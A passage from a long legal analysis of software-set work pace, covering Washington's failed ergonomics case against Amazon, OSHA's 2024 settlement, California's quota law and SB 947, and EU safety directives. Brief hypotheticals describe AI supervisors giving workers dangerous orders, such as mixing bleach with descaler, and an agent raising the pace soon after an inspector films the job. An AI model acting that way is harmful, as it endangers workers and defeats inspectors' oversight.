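In Washington State, an appeal doesn't automatically suspend the employer's duty to fix the alleged hazard. Under federal law, employers generally don't have to act until a contested case is over. Amazon asked the state's Board of Industrial Insurance Appeals, which hears appeals against L&I's citations, to suspend the duty at Kent. The company described the changes as a "fundamental redesign and retrofit" of most of a 1.1-million-square-foot building. The state replied that the citation let Amazon choose its own methods, and that the litigation could take four more years.

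The board refused in May 2022 because Amazon had not given its workers the notice the law requires. Amazon sued in federal court, arguing that it was denied due process because it was ordered to fix hazards before anyone had proved they existed. Judge John Coughenour ruled against the company in March 2023, according to GlobeSt's *Federal Court Rules Amazon Can't Delay Warehouse Safety Upgrade* (2023). He wrote that notice was more than a technicality because it gave the employees most affected a chance to be heard.

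An interim duty of this kind is especially useful when the danger comes from software, because an employer may change the software's targets or replace the whole system several times before a court decides whether the first version was dangerous.

The trial opened on 24 July 2023 before Judge Stephen Pfeifer. The Columbian's *Trial pits Amazon against WA in warehouse worker safety showdown* reports that a lawyer for the state called it the first ergonomics case Washington had litigated in nearly 30 years. The four fines came to only $81,000, but if L&I had won, Amazon would have had to change the work, and other regulators would have had a model to follow.

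Much of the argument was about the tools L&I used to measure risk. Amazon said that L&I's methods ignored how much the work varies and that L&I had used them incorrectly. L&I answered that the tools probably understated the risk, since they are based on an eight-hour day and Amazon's shifts lasted ten. The state's lawyer, Elliott Furst, added that an employer couldn't create a uniquely unsafe workplace and then complain about being held to the usual standards.

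Amazon's objection is reasonable for a picker who handles a sofa cushion and then a bag of dog food. It is weaker for the outbound scanners, because 19 lifts a minute exceeds the NIOSH equation's limit whatever the parcels weigh. Pauses could still matter if the inspectors happened to film busy stretches. There was also suspicion that work was slower than usual during an inspection. L&I's ergonomist Richard Goggins testified that at DuPont, the line feeding the worker he was watching stopped abruptly while other stations kept going. Amazon said such pauses were normal. A few months of scan records for each station would have shown how long busy stretches usually last and whether package flow was unusually slow on the day of the visit.

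Amazon said it set pace goals only for its lowest performers and that these goals were easy to meet. It also pointed to recordable injury rates that had fallen since 2018 by 16% at Kent and 40% at DuPont. Goggins described a wearable device Amazon used at Kent, which vibrates when a worker adopts an awkward posture. He thought it was little use without a slower pace, because workers had no time to correct their posture.

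### Which element failed

In July 2024 Judge Pfeifer vacated all four citations. He found that Amazon had a robust health and safety programme and that L&I had been "unpersuasive" in linking the high injury rates to specific jobs, as Bend Bulletin's *Amazon scores another victory in WA warehouse safety trial* (2024) reported. Amazon said in Insurance Journal that the state had too little evidence that the pace was hazardous. Both accounts indicate that L&I lost on the first element. It didn't prove that the cited jobs were hazards, so its case failed regardless of the other three elements.

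The injury figures that may make the ruling seem odd cover the whole building, whereas L&I had cited individual processes. In 2021, Kent recorded 10.5 cases per 100 full-time workers that led to time off, lighter duties or a transfer, compared with 4.0 at American warehouses generally in 2020. Goggins counted 119 musculoskeletal disorders at Kent in 2021, which led to 4,644 lost workdays.

It is hard to link the injury total to particular jobs. If the 119 disorders were spread evenly over the ten hazardous processes, each would have had about 12. A job that averages 12 a year can record anywhere from 6 to 19 by chance, so one year's count can't reliably show that a job is worse than average. L&I would also need the hours people spent in each job to turn the counts into rates. The experts measured individual jobs, but they predicted injuries from posture, weight and frequency instead of counting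 them. The judge appears, from reports of the decision, to have wanted a firmer link between the injuries and the jobs. That is a demanding standard for a law meant to prevent injuries, and L&I disputed his reading of both the facts and the law.

L&I asked the full board to review the decision, saying that it had never prosecuted a case with "even a remotely similar level of injuries" and that it had proved Amazon could reduce the injuries by changing its equipment, processes and expectations. In October 2024 the board declined without giving reasons. L&I said it would appeal to a superior court, which would decide on the evidence already presented. The appeal was still under way that December, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations*. No court appears to have reversed the board since.

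Meanwhile L&I had issued more citations. In June 2023 it cited Amazon over drivers in Sumner who had to load their vans too quickly to lift properly or accept help, according to The Columbian. Their composite lifting index, a version of NIOSH's index for jobs that mix different lifts, was 2.24 and 3.1. The drivers worked for three contractors, but L&I cited only Amazon, because it had created the hazard and the contractors could not correct it. Citing Amazon for this would be harder under the federal clause, which covers only the employer's own employees. The case closely resembles that of a company that lets its software direct another company's staff.

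A month later L&I fined Amazon $85,800 for another willful violation, in Spokane, where workers had filed more than 400 compensation claims for musculoskeletal disorders in three years. Amazon disputed both citations. It objected that in Spokane, as in Kent, L&I had inferred willfulness from earlier citations that were still under appeal. The judge later threw out those earlier citations, which made the objection much stronger.

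### The federal settlement

OSHA's ten cases against Amazon began with inspections in the summer of 2022 and were due for trial in the first half of 2025. Instead, the two sides signed OSHA's *Corporate-Wide Stipulation and Settlement Agreement* (2024) on 18 December 2024. OSHA withdrew every citation item except one, about a television-sorting line in Waukegan, Illinois. It rewrote that item to allege that Amazon had "failed to sufficiently implement" its own policies on pallet jacks, two-person lifts and a technique for sliding heavy boxes, and classed the violation as "low gravity serious".

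The penalty for that one item rose from $15,625 to $145,000. The new figure makes more sense as a payment to settle all the cases. *US Department of Labor announces settlement with Amazon requiring corporate-wide ergonomic measures* reports that the $145,000 was over 90% of what OSHA originally assessed for all the ergonomics citations.

In return, Amazon accepted duties at all its warehouses, sorting centres and delivery stations under federal jurisdiction. Each site must have a trained ergonomics lead and a written risk assessment, which the lead updates every year and whenever a process change increases the risk. The lead must look for feasible controls and put them in place. Amazon must also give workers several ways to complain, one of them anonymous, and discuss its injury trends with OSHA twice a year. Inspectors may check compliance at the ten cited sites without a warrant.

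None of these duties mentions pace, quotas, time off task or discipline. Raising a site's expected rate is arguably a change that increases the risk, so the site would have to update its assessment. But the agreement does not require Amazon to lower any rate or to record what the rate was.

Amazon admitted none of the allegations. It said that the settlement acknowledged its progress and required it to keep following its existing programme, as quoted in Good Morning America's *OSHA reaches largest-of-its-kind settlement with Amazon over hazardous working conditions*. That is a fair reading, since many of the duties begin with the words "shall continue to". But Amazon can no longer quietly drop those practices while the agreement lasts. This has some value at a warehouse like Kent, where the experts had found a well-designed corporate ergonomics standard that local managers didn't seem to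 follow.

The agreement also gives Amazon the first chance to deal with a complaint. When OSHA hears of an ergonomic hazard at a covered site, it normally emails the company, which has two weeks to answer. If OSHA is satisfied with the answer, it doesn't inspect. If Amazon is already testing or using measures that would materially reduce the risk, OSHA accepts that it must prove any further measure is feasible and likely to reduce the hazard beyond what Amazon has done. Essentially the same burden defeated the repetitive-work citations against Pepperidge Farm.

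OSHA had reasons to settle. Washington State had just lost a similar case after a long trial, and a new administration was a month away. The Review Commission had lacked enough members to decide appeals since April 2023, so if OSHA had won before a trial judge, an appeal could have remained undecided for years. The settlement covered several hundred thousand workers immediately, but it did not resolve whether Amazon's pace of work broke the law.

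Amazon's settlement with OSHA has a two-year term, so it ends on 18 December 2026 unless the parties have extended it by a year. Either side could have ended it early after the first year. OSHA's *Corporate-Wide Settlement Agreements*, which lists active agreements and a few expired ones, includes Amazon's. The settlement did not affect a separate investigation by federal prosecutors in New York into whether Amazon had concealed injuries, which the company denies.

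### Federal enforcement now

In August 2026 OSHA extended its special inspection programme for warehouses and distribution centres by five years and clarified when inspectors may widen an inspection, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *OSHA Renews Warehouse Safety Emphasis Program and Expands Inspection Guidance* (2026). The programme began in July 2023, with instructions for inspectors to consider ergonomic and heat hazards during every visit, alongside more familiar ones such as forklifts and blocked exits. It brings inspectors into more buildings but doesn't lower the burden of proof. Inspectors can cite a specific standard for a blocked exit, but they still need all four elements to cite an employer for an exhausting pick rate.

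Faster work makes the body produce more heat, but OSHA has no heat standard in effect, so inspectors have to rely on the General Duty Clause for heat hazards too. In 2019 the Review Commission threw out a citation under the clause against a roofing company, issued after a worker died of heat stroke, because OSHA had not proved that the conditions were a hazard. OSHA proposed a heat standard in August 2024 and held hearings on it the following summer. The proposal would require paid rest breaks above a set heat index, and quotas set by software would have to allow for them.

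OSHA also proposed in July 2025 to stop citing employers under the General Duty Clause for hazards that are inseparable from certain professional activities, such as live entertainment and motor racing. Warehouse work isn't among the examples, and an employer would struggle to argue that a particular pick rate is inseparable from it, since the same warehouse can run at different speeds.

### What the logs could prove

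Software that sets a pace also records it, so a future case need not depend on three days of filming. The records would help most in proving that the employer recognised the hazard. A regulator could show what rate the employer expected, when the employer raised it, how many workers fell behind and whether anyone examined the injuries. Internal studies would be stronger evidence. The Senate HELP Committee described the work of two Amazon teams, Soteria and Elderwand, which both treated pace as a cause of injury. But Amazon rejects Soteria's findings, so even a study like this shows only that some employees recognised a hazard, and the company will say that this doesn't mean the company recognised it.

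An employer that studies its logs may produce evidence against itself, which gives employers a reason not to look. Not looking offers limited protection, because the industry's recognition of a hazard is enough to satisfy the second element. Regulators could weaken the incentive further by giving credit to employers that investigate and then act on what they find.

Logs can also help show that a slower pace is feasible, but slowing down is not always the cheapest measure. Kent's palletisers made 10.6 lifts a minute. Slowing to eight for the lightest items would add about a third to the working time needed to move the same goods. For items of up to 3.4 kg, the limit is three lifts a minute and the work would take about three and a half times as long, so a vacuum lift is the better remedy. For a job only slightly over the limit, a small software change may be enough, and the employer's own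 records could show that some sites already run at the lower rate without trouble. In the settlement, Amazon lists the "computer algorithms" that choose easier shelf heights among its ergonomic controls, so it can hardly claim that software has no role in controlling physical strain.

It is still hard to prove that a faster pace causes injuries. With scan records, a regulator could calculate an injury rate for each job and range of speeds, which would meet at least part of Judge Pfeifer's objection. But Amazon's analysts had such records and still reached opposite conclusions, mainly because faster and slower workers differ in experience and health. A regulator would do better to look for occasions when the software changed the pace for everyone on a line at once, and compare the same workers before and after.

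A single dangerous order from an AI supervisor could be easier to prosecute than a fast pace. Suppose the barista follows an agent's message to use bleach on top of descaler and ends up in hospital. The hazard is obvious, the bottle carries a warning, the gas can kill, and rinsing the sink first is a feasible alternative. The message would also be in the log with a timestamp. The case would be much more like the missing guard than like Kent.

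## What do American laws on quotas and automated discipline add?

Some state legislatures have passed laws on work quotas without waiting for regulators to prove that a fast pace is a hazard. California passed the first American law on warehouse quotas, Assembly Bill 701, in 2021, and at least four other states have followed. These laws require employers to disclose their quotas and forbid quotas that leave no time for breaks or safe working, but none sets a maximum speed. In September 2026 California added SB 947, a law on automated discipline that covers employers of every size. An employer can break either law without injuring anybody, and a failure to give a worker a written quota can be proved without an ergonomist.

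### How California's quota law works

California's warehouse quota law, Assembly Bill 701, begins at section 2100 of the state's Labor Code (LegiScan, *Bill Text*, 2021). It defines quotas to include targets for any period, from a fraction of a second to a whole shift, if missing one can lead to an "adverse employment action". The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Frequently Asked questions on Warehouse Quotas (Assembly Bill 701)* gives as examples 200 packages an hour and clearing a conveyor belt at the speed it runs, so a machine's speed can set a quota even if no number is displayed. Adverse actions include dismissal, a cut in hours and a bad performance review.

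The law covers employers with at least 100 workers at one warehouse or 1,000 across their warehouses in the state. When they hire a worker, they must provide a written description of every quota that applies to the worker, including the penalty for missing it. They may not punish anyone for missing an undisclosed quota. They also may not impose a quota that prevents workers from taking meal or rest breaks, using the toilet (including the walk there and back) or complying with safety law.

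The department applies this ban to indirect pressure too. A quota is unlawful if it is too high for a worker who takes the breaks to meet. A picker who needs 12 seconds an item can just meet a quota of 300 items in every hour by working the full hour, but can pick only 250 in an hour with a ten-minute rest break. A colleague who needs ten seconds an item could take the same break and still reach 300. The law doesn't specify whose speed to use, so the employer will cite the faster picker's speed and the union will cite the slower picker's.

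Time spent complying with safety law counts as productive. If a safety rule requires a ladder, the time a picker spends fetching one shouldn't count against the quota. But scanning software records that time only as a gap between two scans, so the employer needs some way to credit it.

The reference to safety law has more force in California than it would in most states, because California has a standard on repetitive motion injuries. It applies once a doctor has diagnosed, within 12 months, such injuries caused mainly by work in at least two people doing the same job. The employer must then evaluate the job and reduce the strain, and the standard lists work pacing among the possible measures. However, the standard takes effect only after people are hurt, and employers can often improve the workstation instead of slowing the pace.

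Workers who believe a quota made them miss a break or violate a safety rule can request a copy of the quota and their last 90 days of speed data. The employer has 21 days to comply. If it punishes a worker within 90 days of the first request in a year, or of a complaint about a quota, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise. Workers can also ask a court to order compliance.

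When a warehouse's injury rate is at least 1.5 times the average for warehouses, the state's safety or workers' compensation division must notify the Labor Commissioner, who enforces the quota law and decides whether to investigate. The 2023 national average was 4.8 injuries per 100 workers, which would put the threshold at 7.2. A typical Amazon warehouse, at about 6.5, would fall below it, partly because Amazon's own injuries raise the average.

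### Where other states go further

New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon use the same basic model. The most important differences are in the rules for changing a quota. California requires a written description at hiring but has no explicit rule about updating it. Washington requires employers to tell workers about a new quota before it applies and to provide an updated written description within two business days. Minnesota requires written notice at least one working day before an increase.

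Minnesota also defines a quota more broadly, including systems that sort a worker's time into working and not working if the result can affect the person's job. This plainly covers a measure like Amazon's time off task. Minnesota's injury threshold is also lower, at 30% above the industry average. With the 2023 national figure, that would be an injury rate of about 6.2, which a typical Amazon warehouse would exceed. When a warehouse exceeds the threshold, the state must consider an investigation, and the employer's safety committee must meet every month.

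New York gives workers access to their own speed data and to six months of combined data for colleagues doing similar work. The combined data is useful where an employer judges workers against their peers, because a worker's own figures don't show how far behind they are.

New York and Minnesota have separate laws that require large warehouse employers to assess jobs for the risk of musculoskeletal disorders and reduce that risk. New York's law, in force since June 2025, lists rapid pace as a risk factor. These laws are probably more useful for safety than quota disclosure, because a clearly written quota can still set too fast a pace.

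### California's fines against Amazon

In May 2024 California's Labor Commissioner, Lilia García-Brower, fined Amazon $5,901,700 over two warehouses, in Moreno Valley and Redlands. According to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Labor Commissioner Cites Amazon Nearly $6 Million* (2024), the company had failed to give workers written notice of their quotas. 404 Media's *California Fines Amazon $6 Million for 59,017 Separate Warehouse Violations* reports that the state charged $100 per violation and counted 46,697 violations at Moreno Valley and 12,320 at Redlands.

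The violations affected nearly 3,000 workers between October 2023 and March 2024, according to KQED's *California Fines Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Breaking Warehouse Worker Safety Rules*. That is about 20 violations per worker, presumably because the state counted each worker once per pay period. The fine comes to about $2,000 per worker, which is a large penalty for missing paperwork, though small for a company of Amazon's size.

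Amazon replied that it has no fixed quotas, and later told the Senate the same. It told the Commissioner's office that it didn't need a quota system because it compares workers with their peers.

The wording of the law gives this argument some support. A ranking arguably doesn't require a "specified" speed, because the speed a picker needs depends on how everyone else works. If the slowest 5% in a given week turn out to have managed fewer than 234 items an hour, a picker needed 234 to be safe from discipline, but nobody could have written that number down at the start of the week. A week is also longer than the law's maximum period of one shift.

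But the measure is still items per hour, even if Amazon averages it over a week, and pickers told the Senate HELP Committee that managers expected particular hourly rates. One worker, Carrie Stone, told CalMatters (2024) that people who don't make their rate get a write-up or a verbal coaching. If managers did give workers hourly figures and write up those who missed them, the Commissioner has the better case. Amazon's reading would also have the odd result of letting an employer escape the duty to disclose by replacing a number with a ranking, which tells workers even less about how fast they must work.

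Amazon appealed, and García-Brower said her office would defend the citations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon warehouses in Inland Empire are fined $6 million* (2024). A hearing officer can affirm, modify or dismiss a citation in such appeals, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' explanation in another case involving Amazon. More than two years later, no decision on the quota fines appears to be public. Even if the state wins, Amazon will have to disclose its quotas but not lower them, because the citations didn't allege that the pace was unsafe.

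### SB 947 and automated discipline

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), defines an automated decision system as a process based on machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI that issues "simplified output", such as a score or a recommendation. The output must assist or replace human judgement and materially affect people. A target calculated from colleagues' scan times would probably qualify, but a fixed 15-second target that a manager typed into a scanner probably wouldn't. An AI supervisor's advice on how to move a shelving unit is harder to classify. A paragraph of instructions isn't very simplified, but it is a recommendation, so a court may well include it.

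Section 1522(a)(1), the part most relevant to safety, forbids an employer to use such a system to violate occupational safety law or prevent compliance with it. This works best alongside a specific safety standard. For example, California's indoor heat standard entitles workers to cool-down rests when they feel the need. An employer whose software treats those rests as idle time and marks workers down for them could be violating both SB 947 and the heat standard.

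The section does much less about a work pace that no safety standard addresses. It forbids software from breaking safety law, but that doesn't determine whether a pace of 350 picks an hour breaks the law. The Labor Commissioner would therefore have to prove roughly what Washington State failed to prove against Amazon. The phrase "prevent compliance" may help a little, because it could cover software that leaves workers no time for a required precaution, even if nobody is hurt.

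Under the more detailed rules on discipline, an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss anyone. If it relies on one "primarily", a person must corroborate the decision. The reviewer can use personnel files, witness interviews or other evidence, but can also use the same data that produced the system's output. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use it.

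CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), written by a law firm that represents employers, says a manager will need to review evaluations, personnel files, work product, peer reviews and witness interviews. Reviewing these would be a sensible precaution, but the law lists them only as examples. If the Amazon worker in Washington State whose record showed 48 minutes of unexplained inactivity had worked in California, a reviewer could have looked at the same scans, found the same 48 minutes and called the output corroborated. The worker's best reply would have been that the scans were "incomplete" because they don't show trips to the toilet. The law doesn't require employers to measure how often reviewers catch such errors.

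When the employer tells a worker about a decision based primarily on software, it must also give the worker a separate notice in plain language. The notice must explain the software's role, confirm that a person reviewed the decision, name someone the worker can contact and state that retaliation is illegal. The worker can then ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of the data used.

SB 947 would have applied to Luna's shop in San Francisco, although the shop is far too small for the quota law and isn't a warehouse. If Andon Labs had dismissed the late employee after July 2027, it would have had to check Luna's recommendation against the attendance records and give the employee the notice. The company might have argued that it didn't rely primarily on Luna, since human staff requested the review and supplied part of the disciplinary history. The law doesn't define "primarily", but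 once someone shows that an employer used an automated system in a disciplinary decision, the employer has to prove that it complied or didn't rely primarily on the system.

That reversal of the burden of proof applies only to the discipline rules. An authority that accuses an employer of using software to break safety law still has to prove it, even though the employer holds the logs.

The penalty is $500 per violation, so a site that issued ten uncorroborated disciplinary warnings a week would face $260,000 a year in penalties. If an employer gives 1,000 workers an unsafe target, the law doesn't make clear whether that counts as one violation or 1,000, so the penalty could be $500 or $500,000. The Commissioner can also order temporary relief during an investigation, which could matter more than the fine if it requires the employer to slow the software down.

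Only public authorities can enforce the law directly. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, lists the Labor Commissioner, the attorney general and local prosecutors, and states that there is no private right of action. California's Private Attorneys General Act lets employees sue on the state's behalf for many Labor Code penalties, and SB 947 doesn't mention it. Lawyers may well test whether employees can use that act to enforce SB 947. Unions can agree to waive the law if the collective agreement protects workers from algorithmic management by other means.

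### What the legislature took out

SB 947 was a second attempt after Newsom vetoed its predecessor, SB 7, in October 2025. In his veto message, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), he objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that would have applied to even the most innocuous tools. He also thought banning customer ratings as the main input would remove a good way to reward high performers, and he asked for rules aimed at specific misuse.

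McNerney, who wrote both bills, responded to the veto by dropping the duty to tell workers about a system before using it from SB 947. This was a loss for safety, because advance notice lets workers and inspectors ask about a system before it sets a harmful pace. Under SB 947, employers give notice after they have decided to punish someone.

The legislature then narrowed the new bill several times. The table compares three versions: the April text in the Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *SB 947* (2026), the text the Assembly committee considered in June, and the final law.

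| | April | June | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees and contractors | Employees and contractors | Employees |
| Decisions covered | Discipline, dismissal, account deactivation | Discipline, dismissal, account deactivation | Discipline, dismissal |
| When a human check is required | Whenever the system assists | When the employer relies primarily on it | When the employer relies primarily on it |
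| What the check involves | Independent investigation | Independent investigation | Corroboration, possibly from the same data |
| What workers can obtain | Copy of 12 months of data | Copy of 12 months of data | Description of the data |
| Workers' own right to sue | Yes | No | No |

The last amendment changed "worker" to "employee", as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show. LegiScan's *CA SB947* (2026) dates that amendment to 21 August, nine days before the Assembly vote. The change excluded most food couriers and ride-hailing drivers from the bill, since California generally treats them as independent contractors under Proposition 22, a 2020 ballot measure. The amendment also removed account deactivation, the usual way for an app to dismiss someone. Uber and Lyft were among the bill's registered opponents.

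The drafters missed a few places in the final law, which still forbids action against a "worker" for exercising legal rights and refers once to a "deactivation decision" in the rule on the burden of proof. A contractor's lawyer could try to build a case on this leftover wording, but the case would be weak because the definitions and main duties refer to employees.

In June the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade associations still complained that the bill covered low-risk tools in every industry and would expose the smallest employers to costly lawsuits. After the last amendments, California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) repeated the complaint about low-risk tools. That complaint seems weak against the amended bill, because the human check and the notice apply only to discipline and dismissal, so an employer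 that uses software only to schedule shifts has almost nothing new to do. The burden is greater for a small shop that has no personnel department and whose time clock recommends a warning for lateness.

Supporters of the bill, led by the unions, cited a survey by ResumeBuilder, a careers website, in which 60% of managers used AI for critical decisions about workers and a fifth of those managers let it decide alone. That would be 12% of managers, well above the 2% of decisions that European companies described as fully automated, though the two surveys asked different questions. The supporters also argued that algorithmic speed quotas had caused excessive injuries at Amazon, but the law's rules on discipline do not directly lower quotas. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), celebrated the signing and said there was "clearly still work to be done".

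### Federal bills and attempts at preemption

Congress has passed no comparable law. The Warehouse Worker Protection Act, a bill from May 2024, would have extended quota rules nationwide and ordered OSHA to write an ergonomics standard. That order would have lifted the restriction Congress imposed when it repealed OSHA's first ergonomics standard in 2001. The No Robot Bosses Act, first introduced in 2023, would have barred employers from relying only on automated systems for employment decisions and required that the systems be tested before use.

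Federal politicians have made more serious efforts to stop the states. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulate AI or automated decision systems, wording that would have clearly covered a law like SB 947. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. When Newsom signed SB 947, he criticised Trump for the lack of comprehensive federal rules, according to ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). A day earlier, Trump had announced a voluntary accord under which technology leaders would police themselves.

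Quota laws are less exposed to this kind of attack because they apply equally to a quota written on a whiteboard, but the Occupational Safety and Health Act limits them in a different way. A state can regulate a safety issue while no federal standard covers it. Once one does, the state generally needs a federally approved safety programme to keep regulating that issue. California, Minnesota, Oregon and Washington have programmes that cover private employers, but New York's covers only public ones. A federal ergonomics standard could therefore displace New York's law on musculoskeletal risks in private warehouses, unless Congress protected it.

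### A target that changes every hour

Suppose a California warehouse with 300 pickers lets an AI agent set each person's target every hour, based on the backlog, the items and the picker's recent speed. Over a week of five eight-hour shifts, the agent sets 12,000 targets. Each one is a quota if missing it can lead to a penalty. Calling the targets suggestions wouldn't change that if pickers who often miss them have their hours cut.

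None of these numbers existed when the pickers were hired, so the employer can't have disclosed them then. It could describe the method, for example as "between 200 and 320 items an hour, depending on demand", but the law requires the quantified number of tasks. If the law is read literally, the employer could never discipline anyone for missing an hourly target. A court might instead accept a written message at the start of each hour, which would serve the law's purpose reasonably well but give pickers no time to object. In Minnesota the agent couldn't raise a target during a shift, because the state requires a working day's notice. In Washington it could, but it might replace the target another 15 times before the written update was due.

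Breaks are also harder to make up for under hourly targets. A five-minute trip to the toilet takes up 1% of an eight-hour shift but 8% of an hour, so a picker who can just manage 300 items in a full hour gets only 275. A fixed daily quota would let the picker catch up gradually. The agent could lower the target for that hour, which isn't possible with a printed quota, but someone would have to tell it about the trip.

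Suppose a picker asks for 90 days of speed data. Over the next 90 days, the agent will set the picker around 500 new targets. If the picker misses some of the higher targets and receives a warning, the law presumes retaliation, and the employer will need records showing why the agent raised those targets. An explanation the agent writes afterwards would be poor evidence, so the employer would do better to keep the inputs the agent used when it set each target, along with the targets of other pickers in similar conditions.

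SB 947 would require a person to corroborate the warning if the employer relied primarily on the agent. The reviewer could confirm from the log that the picker reached only 270 against a target of 310, without considering whether 310 was safe.

The agent might also set a target that allows workers to take every break but still overloads their bodies. At 480 lifts an hour all day, a 10 kg carton is more than twice the weight NIOSH recommends, even in good conditions. Both California laws forbid targets that prevent compliance with safety law, but neither sets a lifting limit. The agent may also change the pace soon after an inspector films the job, making the measurement out of date. The employer could solve much of this by setting a ceiling for each type of item, disclosing it at hiring and preventing the agent from exceeding it. The agent could still vary the target below the ceiling, and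 the inspector would have a fixed number to test.

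## What does European law require of employers and platforms?

Employers in the European Union had a duty to consider the pace of work before software began to set it. The Framework Directive on safety and health, formally the EU's *Council Directive of 12 June 1989 on the introduction of measures* (1989), covers public and private employers in nearly every sector. A directive is a law each member state must write into its own legislation, so a warehouse in Poland follows the Polish version. The Framework Directive protects employees but not self-employed people, which leaves out many couriers. A newer directive on platform work fills part of that gap, but most member states have missed the deadline for adopting it.

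### A 1989 rule on fixed work-rates

Article 5 of the Framework Directive makes the employer responsible for workers' safety and health "in every aspect related to the work". Article 6 lists the principles employers must follow, such as combating risks at source and putting collective protection before individual precautions. Employers must also adapt the work to the individual, with the aim of "alleviating monotonous work and work at a predetermined work-rate" and reducing their effect on health. A scanner that allows fifteen seconds per item sets such a work-rate, although the drafters presumably had assembly lines in mind.

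Before a European warehouse introduces such scanners, the employer must consult workers or their representatives about what the technology means for their safety. It must also assess the risks and train people to use the scanners. When it gives someone a task, it has to consider that person's capabilities, so a limping picker should get more time or different work. If it later raises the target, it must adjust its precautions. Workers who think the precautions are inadequate can appeal to the safety authority, even if nobody has been hurt.

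Software that sets personal targets for pickers would better fit the directive's principle of adapting work to the individual if it lowered a picker's target when they were tired, new or recovering from an injury. Software that simply raises the target of anyone who works fast serves the employer's interest in output rather than the worker's health.

The baristas in Stockholm are employees, so the Framework Directive protects them too. Their employer must give them appropriate instructions, and a suggestion to cook whole eggs in a high-speed oven is not appropriate. Under Article 8, workers in serious and imminent danger who can't reach their immediate superior must be able to take appropriate steps, and the employer may not penalise them for it unless they were careless or negligent. This rule is relevant to AI supervisors because an agent may be offline or slow to answer, as Luna sometimes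 was in San Francisco. European staff in that position should know in advance that they can leave the building without the agent's permission.

Article 13 of the Working Time Directive (European Union, *Directive 2003/88/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2003) repeats the principle of adapting work to the worker, including the words on predetermined work-rates. It applies when an employer organises work in a certain pattern, with particular emphasis on breaks. Its wording is weaker than the Framework Directive's main duty because the employer only has to take account of the principle.

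The Working Time Directive also entitles workers to 11 consecutive hours of rest in every 24 hours and a break in any working day of more than six hours, and it limits their average week to 48 hours. An employed courier who worked 63 hours a week, the median in the Guangzhou survey, would exceed that limit by 15 hours. But countries can allow exceptions, and these limits don't protect self-employed couriers.

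### Why enforcement has been rare

European safety regulators have rarely challenged a pace set by software, partly because neither directive sets a maximum rate. An inspector can easily identify an employer that has no risk assessment. But if the employer has done one and concluded that 300 items an hour is acceptable, the inspector needs much the same evidence to challenge that conclusion as Washington State tried to assemble against Amazon.

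The law has also been unclear about stress. In an Oxford thesis on Article 13, *The ‘Humanisation of Work’ Principle*, Helme (2025) concludes that the Framework Directive probably covers foreseeable physical harm from an excessive pace of work, but that its coverage of psychosocial risks is more disputed. The EU's Court of Justice remarked in passing, in a 2021 judgment about stand-by time, that employers must prevent psychosocial risks, including stress and burnout, but it has never interpreted Article 13.

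Helme also doubts that risk assessments work well for this kind of harm. Employers often assess risks once, concentrate on injuries that could bring them to court, and treat stress as an advanced topic to leave until later. They also have wide discretion over which risks need action. These criticisms are most convincing for unpredictable schedules, where the harm may be a missed family event or a cancelled plan. Because an employer can count lifts, weigh boxes and compare the results with a recognised limit, the criticisms are less convincing for the pace of physical work.

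Assessments can also go out of date when software learns from new data. Cefaliello, Moore and Donoghue (2023), in *Making algorithmic management safe and healthy for workers*, complain that workers' representatives have no legal way to trigger a new one. But the Framework Directive requires employers to respond to changing circumstances and lets representatives ask for protective measures. Enforcing those provisions would solve part of the problem without a new law.

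In 2012 a court in Lyon applied the general safety duty to software when it banned a regional branch of the savings bank Caisse d'Epargne from managing its staff by "benchmark", a computer system that continually compared the performance of branches and employees. Staff had no fixed target except to do better than everyone else, and occupational doctors had warned about the effects on their health. An appeal court lifted the ban in 2014, after the bank had changed the system. Amazon also compares workers at the same site with each other every week, so an employer in France probably can't avoid the safety duty by replacing a quota with a ranking.

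### What the Platform Work Directive adds

The Platform Work Directive, formally the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), explicitly addresses algorithmic management. It covers companies that organise people's paid work at a customer's request, at least partly online, and use automated systems to monitor the workers or make decisions about them. This includes food-delivery apps but not ordinary warehouses, however much software they use. A site like RentAHuman might qualify for errands in Europe if its software played a significant role in matching people to tasks, but not if it only displayed advertisements.

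Under Article 12, a platform must evaluate the risks its automated systems pose to workers' safety and health, particularly accidents, psychosocial harm and physical strain. It must then assess whether its safeguards suit those risks and introduce appropriate protective measures. For a delivery app, a serious evaluation would check whether riders can meet their deadlines without speeding or running red lights. It would also cover heat, long hours, heavy bags and the effect of a low score on later work.

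Article 12 also forbids platforms from using these systems in a way that puts "undue pressure" on workers or otherwise endangers their physical or mental health. The directive doesn't define undue pressure. In the earlier four-kilometre example, couriers who stopped at every light took 20 minutes, but the software eventually allowed only 15. If couriers lost pay or access to shifts for being late, the platform would struggle to justify the pressure, because couriers could avoid the penalty only by breaking traffic law. A bonus for one more delivery at midnight is harder to classify, since a tired rider can decline it but may need the money.

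The ban on undue pressure has no exception for measures that cost too much. A platform could still raise cost indirectly by claiming that some pressure is normal in a delivery business and therefore not "undue". Courts will have to decide how far to accept that argument.

Unions and platforms can agree on different safety arrangements if a member state allows it and the agreement respects workers' overall protection. This could be useful because the directive gives no figures, and a collective agreement can specify how many extra minutes riders get for rain or a slow restaurant.

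### Human oversight every two years

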